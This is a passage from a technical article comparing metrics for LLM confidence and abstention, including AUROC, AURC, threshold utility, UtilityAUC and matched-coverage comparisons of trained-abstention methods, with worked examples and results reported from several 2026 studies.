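| Qwen2.5 3B after training | 51.2% | 1.02 | 31% |

The trained version of Qwen2.5 3B had the highest type-2 *d'*, although it got almost half the questions wrong. Park and colleagues trained it by making many slightly altered copies of the model, rewarding those that answered correctly and judged their own knowledge correctly, and moving the parameters towards the best-performing copies.

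Park and colleagues taught a model invented facts, then used only ordinary trivia to train it to judge what it knew. They wanted to check that the model had not merely learned which topics sound familiar. It became better at telling which invented facts it knew. Someone with only a record of the model's trivia results would know nothing about those facts, so this is better evidence of self-knowledge than a high AUROC on trivia. But some invented facts may be easier to learn than others, and a model could use that difference to guess which ones it knew.

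### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Researchers who study calibration face a similar problem when they compare models of different accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, give the example of two models that put full confidence in every answer. The more accurate one gets the better calibration score, even though the two models treat confidence identically. The researchers propose a framework called ACE (Accuracy-Controlled Evaluation), which compares two models in three ways:

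- **Instance-aligned:** keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- **Distribution-aligned:** keep every question, but weight one model's right and wrong answers so that its accuracy matches the other's.
- **Candidate-aligned:** have both models rate the same answers, including each other's.

The study made 120 comparisons between smaller and larger models, or between versions with more and less reasoning, using five sets of questions and three kinds of confidence score. The model with the better raw calibration error stayed ahead under all three controls in only 28.3 percent of them. Reversals were much more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than ten percentage points.

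ACE was built for calibration error and the Brier score, and its default method, distribution alignment, would not change AUROC. If one model is 80 percent accurate and the other 60 percent, the method weights the first model's right answers by 0.75 and its wrong answers by 2, so that both models have a weighted accuracy of 60 percent. This changes only the proportions of right and wrong answers, which do not affect AUROC. AURC and AUGRC would change, and AUGRC would then rank the two models in the same order as AUROC.

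Candidate alignment would make AUROCs directly comparable, because both models would rate the same right and wrong answers. But it tests how well a model grades answers, including some that another model wrote. Yang and colleagues also warn that a model may favour its own answers.

Instance alignment carries over more naturally. It would keep only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong, which meets the main objection of Ashukha and colleagues to comparing AUROCs. Yang and colleagues kept a median of 78 percent of the questions. For AUROC, however, the number of shared errors matters more than the total number of questions kept. If two models each get 95 percent of 1,000 questions right and their errors are unrelated, they will share only two or three.

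Instance alignment also discards the questions most useful for testing self-knowledge, those that one model got right and the other got wrong. Suppose both models' confidence reflected only how hard a question is, and so ranked these questions in the same order. Every pair in the correct order for one model would then be in the wrong order for the other, and their AUROCs on these questions would add up to exactly 1. A sum clearly above 1 would mean that the confidence scores contain information about the individual models. But an outside predictor who knew that one model was strong in history and the other in chemistry could also get a sum above 1, so the models' own scores would be evidence of self-knowledge only if their sum was higher than the predictor's.

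## Which metric fits which decision, and what if a model only says "I don't know"?

AURC averages over every coverage level, but anyone who uses a model must choose one threshold. That choice may depend on how many errors are acceptable, how many questions people can handle themselves, or how harmful a mistake is, and each of these calls for a different comparison.

### A fixed error limit or a fixed workload

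A publisher that accepts errors in at most 15 percent of its automatic replies to readers should compare models by coverage at that selective risk, which is the largest share of questions each model can answer within the limit. A help desk whose staff can handle 30 percent of the questions needs a model to answer the other 70 percent, so it should compare selective risk at 70 percent coverage.

Models S and T both get six of ten questions right, but which one is better depends on the requirement.

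| Requirement | Model S | Model T |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage with at most 10% errors | 0% | 30% |
| Coverage with at most 15% errors | 70% | 30% |
| Selective risk at 30% coverage | 33% | 0% |
| Selective risk at 70% coverage | 14% | 43% |

Model S's most confident answer is wrong, so its selective risk stays above 15 percent for the first six answers and falls to 14 percent at the seventh. An evaluator who lowers the threshold step by step and stops at the first violation would wrongly conclude that Model S can't meet the limit.

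The table also assumes the best threshold for each model, which nobody knows before grading the answers. In practice, people choose the threshold using other questions, and the error rate on new ones can be very different. Terven and colleagues calibrated their confidence scores on TriviaQA and then applied the same calibration to NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. If the scores are well calibrated, at least 65 percent of the answers given at a threshold of 0.65 should be right. On TriviaQA, 77 percent were right with the model's own score and 84 percent with the trained selector. On NQ-Open, 37 and 54 percent were right.

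### When the cost of an error is known

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs *L*, and abstaining is worth nothing. An answer with probability *p* of being right is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is positive when *p* is above

$$t=\frac{L}{1+L}$$

*t* is 0.75 if an error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, and 0.9 if it does nine times as much.

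The scoring rule of Terven and colleagues keeps these proportions by giving 1 − *t* points for a right answer and −*t* for a wrong one. The average score over all questions is

$$\text{utility}(t)=\text{coverage}\times(1-\text{selective risk}-t)$$

Utility is positive only if the system's accuracy on the questions it answers is above *t*. A system that always abstains scores 0, so a negative utility means a user would do better without the system.

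The next table gives the utility of Models S and T when each uses its best cut-off.

| *t* | Model S, seven answers | Model T, three answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.120 | S |
| 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.075 | Equal |
| 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.060 | T |
| 0.90 | −0.030 (0 if it abstains throughout) | 0.030 | T |

Model S gives four more answers than Model T and gets three more right, so the extra answers are worth having only if *t* is below 0.75. AUROC ranks Model S higher and AURC ranks Model T higher, so each metric's ranking is right for some users and wrong for others.

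If the user fixes the threshold at *t* in advance, utility also depends on calibration, which neither AUROC nor AURC measures. On NQ-Open, Terven and colleagues' selector had an AUROC of 0.787, versus 0.648 for the model's own score. Its utility was still negative, at −0.016 for a threshold of 0.65 and −0.008 for 0.85, so abstaining from every question would have scored better. Some of this loss may come from the exact-match grading, which rejected valid answers. After a partial human review, the selector's average utility rose from −0.012 to −0.004, with an interval that included zero.

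Selective risk on its own can mislead in the other direction, because it can be zero when a model answers almost nothing. On TriviaQA at a threshold of 0.85, the model's own score accepted only two of 2,000 answers, both right. The selector answered 20.9 percent of the questions and got 11.3 percent of those wrong, but its utility was 0.0078, about fifty times the 0.00015 of the model's own score.

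### When some errors cost more than others

A single value of *t* treats all errors as equally harmful. AURC does too, because its formula uses only the order of right and wrong answers. Suppose two systems give the same ten answers, and two of those answers are wrong, one giving a dangerous drug dose and the other the wrong year for a film. Ranked by confidence, the first system puts the dose second and the film year ninth, and the second system swaps them. Their AUROC, AURC and AUGRC are identical, but only the first system gives the dangerous dose to a user who accepts the top five answers.

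Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, proved this for any two systems whose errors have the same ranks but reduce utility by different amounts. They propose a measure called UtilityAUC. To compute it, they replace every response with an abstention, restore the responses in order of confidence, and average the total utility across these steps. They then rescale the result so that the worst possible system scores 0 and the best scores 1. The weight of a response falls linearly with its rank, as in AUGRC.

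UtilityAUC and AURC can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose two otherwise identical systems each rank ten answers and get only one wrong. System A's error is in second place and costs 1, while system B's is in sixth place and costs more. B has the better AURC because its error comes later, but UtilityAUC ranks B lower if that error costs more than about 2.8.

To estimate such costs, Lei and colleagues collected 15,000 questions. Half have an answer, and half call for a refusal, for example because information is missing. Language models repeatedly compared four questions at a time and picked the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. A statistical model turned these choices into costs from 0.07 to 105, with the median set at 2. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the order by cost had a rank correlation of 0.71 with an order based on 25 people's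 judgments.

A right answer or an appropriate refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses its estimated cost, and an unnecessary refusal loses 2. When a question has an answer, the model should therefore give its own answer if the probability of being right is at least

$$\frac{L-2}{1+L}$$

For a medical question with an error cost of 14.56, a model needs an 81 percent chance of being right for answering to score as well as refusing. For any question with an error cost of 2 or less, this threshold is zero or below, so even a wild guess scores at least as well as a refusal. The threshold depends on the chosen refusal penalty of 2, and a user may want a different one. The ranking of models changed little for penalties between 0.5 and 4, but substantially at 16 and above.

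Lei and colleagues tested 20 models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on answerable questions, at 75.0 percent, but ranked fourteenth on UtilityAUC. It refused only 62.4 percent of the questions that called for a refusal. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 91.9 percent of them and ranked first on UtilityAUC, although it ranked tenth on accuracy, at 61.7 percent.

The 20 models form 190 pairs. Based on the published figures, accuracy on answerable questions and UtilityAUC rank 82 of them (43 percent) in opposite orders. Most of these disagreements arise because UtilityAUC counts refusals, not because it applies different penalties to errors. A simple average of accuracy and the share of required refusals that a model makes ignores those penalties, yet it disagrees with UtilityAUC on only 27 pairs.

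The experiment does not show how often UtilityAUC would reverse an AURC ranking, because Lei and colleagues did not calculate AURC for these models. They also scored every answer as 1 and every refusal as 0, so the main results do not test how a model orders its answers by confidence. On a subset of 3,000 questions, asking five models for a confidence percentage raised UtilityAUC by 0.029 to 0.065, so the percentages captured useful differences in confidence that a yes-or-no signal leaves out.

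### Models that abstain in words

A model that either answers or writes "I don't know" has one coverage and one selective risk, and so one point on the risk-coverage plot instead of a curve. AUROC is still possible if the researcher treats answering as high confidence and declining as low confidence. Let *H* be the hit rate, the share of its right answers that the model gives, and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of its wrong answers that it gives. A pair is in the correct order if the model gives the right answer and withholds the wrong one, and it is tied if the model gives or withholds both. Counting ties as half,

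$$\text{AUROC}=H(1-F)+\frac{HF+(1-H)(1-F)}{2}=\frac{1+H-F}{2}$$

Suppose Model P gives its six most confident answers and says "I don't know" to the other four questions. These include five of its six right answers and one of its four wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.79, compared with 0.83 for the full ranking.

This calculation requires the answers that Model P withheld. A researcher who sees only five right answers, one wrong answer and four refusals can't compute *H* or *F*. AUROC would be 0.90 if all four withheld answers were wrong and 0.28 if all four were right. The researcher therefore has to make the model answer the questions it declined, for example with a different prompt, and the new prompt may change how well it answers.

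An AUROC calculated from yes-or-no replies also depends on how readily a model says it knows. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same type-2 *d'*, but their AUROCs work out at about 0.59 and 0.66. GPT 5.2 said "yes" so often that about three quarters of its pairs were tied, compared with about half for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Studies of trained abstention often report a single score over all questions instead. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that every such score implicitly assigns a value to abstention. Abstaining is worth the same as a wrong answer under overall accuracy, the same as a right answer under hallucination rate (the share of all questions answered wrongly), and halfway between under accuracy minus hallucination rate. These scores correspond to threshold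 utility with *t* set to 0, 1 and 0.5.

In one example, a model answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right, while a second model answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent right. Measured over all questions, the first has the lower hallucination rate (0.05 percent against 8 percent), and the second has the higher accuracy (72 percent against 4.95 percent). Neither score shows which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also be 99 percent accurate if it answered only the 5 percent of questions it was most confident about.

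### Trained abstention at matched coverage

Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the two approaches at the same coverage. They counted how many questions were answered by a model trained to abstain, then accepted the same number of most confident answers from a model that answers everything. They tested the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA.

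They tested three ways of training a model to abstain:

- **R-Tuning** teaches a model to follow each answer with "I am sure" or "I am unsure". The researchers counted "unsure" as an abstention.
- **TruthRL** uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and, by default, 0 for abstaining.
- **UCPO** has the same three outcomes but adjusts the value of abstaining during training.

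For comparison, they applied confidence thresholds to the original models and to versions trained only to answer correctly. The table shows selective risk averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set, with either semantic entropy or a probe of the model's internal activity as the confidence score.

| Trained to abstain | Selective risk | Original model with semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
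|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

Risks are comparable only within a row, because each method has its own coverage. Applying thresholds to the original models gave a lower average risk than R-Tuning and UCPO. TruthRL's average risk was lower still, but not because it was better at choosing which questions to decline. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original models had answered 84.3 percent wrong, compared with 84.6 percent of those withheld by semantic entropy and 59.5 percent of those withheld by a score based on average token probability.

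TruthRL's advantage came from better answers. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, both approaches answered 72.7 percent of the questions, and TruthRL's selective risk was 5.9 percentage points lower. Better answers reduced the risk by 6.1 points, while slightly worse choices about which questions to decline raised it by 0.2. For the questions TruthRL declined, this breakdown uses the original model's answers. TruthRL might have answered some of those questions correctly after training, so the breakdown judges its choices by whether the original model was right.

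Training only for accuracy improved the answers by a similar amount. It also lowered AURC in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and confidence score, and in many of those AUROC got worse.

The evidence for the accuracy-trained models is weaker against TruthRL than against the other two methods. The accuracy-trained model with a probe was compared with three versions of TruthRL that had different rewards for abstaining. It had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average across all 27. On Qwen3-8B its risk was 5 points lower on average, but on the other two models it was 0.3 points higher.

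Matched coverage can't be used to compare two models that each have only one operating point. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, R-Tuning answered 48.6 percent of the questions and got 12.2 percent of those wrong, while TruthRL answered 72.7 percent and got 16.2 percent of those wrong. By threshold utility, TruthRL is better when *t* is below about 0.76, R-Tuning is better between about 0.76 and 0.88, and abstaining from every question is better than using either model above that.

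Users can't easily change the operating point of a model trained to abstain. Raising TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 moved coverage by less than 5 points in eight of the nine combinations. Terven and colleagues trained a model to follow a threshold stated in the prompt, but increasing the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced its coverage on TriviaQA by only 2 points.

Adding a confidence score to the model gives some control over its coverage. Zhang and colleagues fitted a probe to the questions that a TruthRL-trained Qwen3-8B chose to answer. The resulting risk-coverage curve ended at the model's own coverage, because there were no answers to the questions it had declined. At low coverage on Natural Questions and PopQA, this combination sometimes had lower risk than the accuracy-trained model.

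### When abstaining counts as correct

Some tests include questions that a model should decline, and count abstaining on them as correct. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026), for example, tested three small models that answer from retrieved passages. The models were supposed to answer when the passages supported the right answer, and to abstain when the evidence was missing or when someone had edited a passage to support a wrong answer.

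Setiawan ranked all decisions, including abstentions, by confidence and calculated AURC by counting every appropriate decision as correct. Coverage is then the share of decisions included so far, not the share of questions answered, and risk is the share of those included decisions that were inappropriate.

This changes which confidence scores abstentions should get. In ordinary selective prediction, withheld answers belong at the bottom of the ranking, but if proper abstentions count as correct, ranking them there makes AURC worse. Suppose a model gives five right answers and one wrong one, and properly abstains four times. If the abstentions have zero confidence and the wrong answer ranks just above them, AURC is 0.065. If the abstentions rank first and the wrong answer last, it is 0.010, although the model's ten decisions are the same.

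The same effect appears in Setiawan's results. One method had a model answer once from the passages and once from memory, and abstain if the two answers conflicted. With this method, the models answered 13.3 percent of misleading cases, down from 41.6 percent with a plain instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, but AURC worsened from 0.434 to 0.451. Setiawan attributes this to setting confidence to zero whenever the answers conflicted. Unnecessary abstentions probably contributed too, since the models declined about half of the well-supported questions they had answered correctly under the plain instruction.

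An AURC of this kind cannot be compared with one calculated only from right and wrong answers. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting selective risk and coverage for questions that have an answer and, separately, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined.

### Choosing a metric

| Purpose | Metric to report | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep errors below a limit | Coverage at that selective risk | How the threshold was chosen, and the error rate on new questions |
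| Answer a fixed share of questions | Selective risk at that coverage | Base accuracy and the rule for ties |
| Weigh errors at a known cost | Threshold utility at *t* | Coverage, selective risk and the data used for calibration |
| Weigh errors with different costs | Utility with a cost for each question | The source of the costs and the penalty for refusing |
| Compare confidence scores on the same answers | AUROC | Numbers of right and wrong answers, with an interval for the difference |
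| Compare systems before choosing a threshold | AURC or AUGRC | Base accuracy and the full risk-coverage curves |
| Compare a model that abstains in words with a confidence threshold | Selective risk at matched coverage | The confidence score used and accuracy before abstaining |
| Test refusals on questions without an answer | Share of those questions declined | Share of answerable questions declined |
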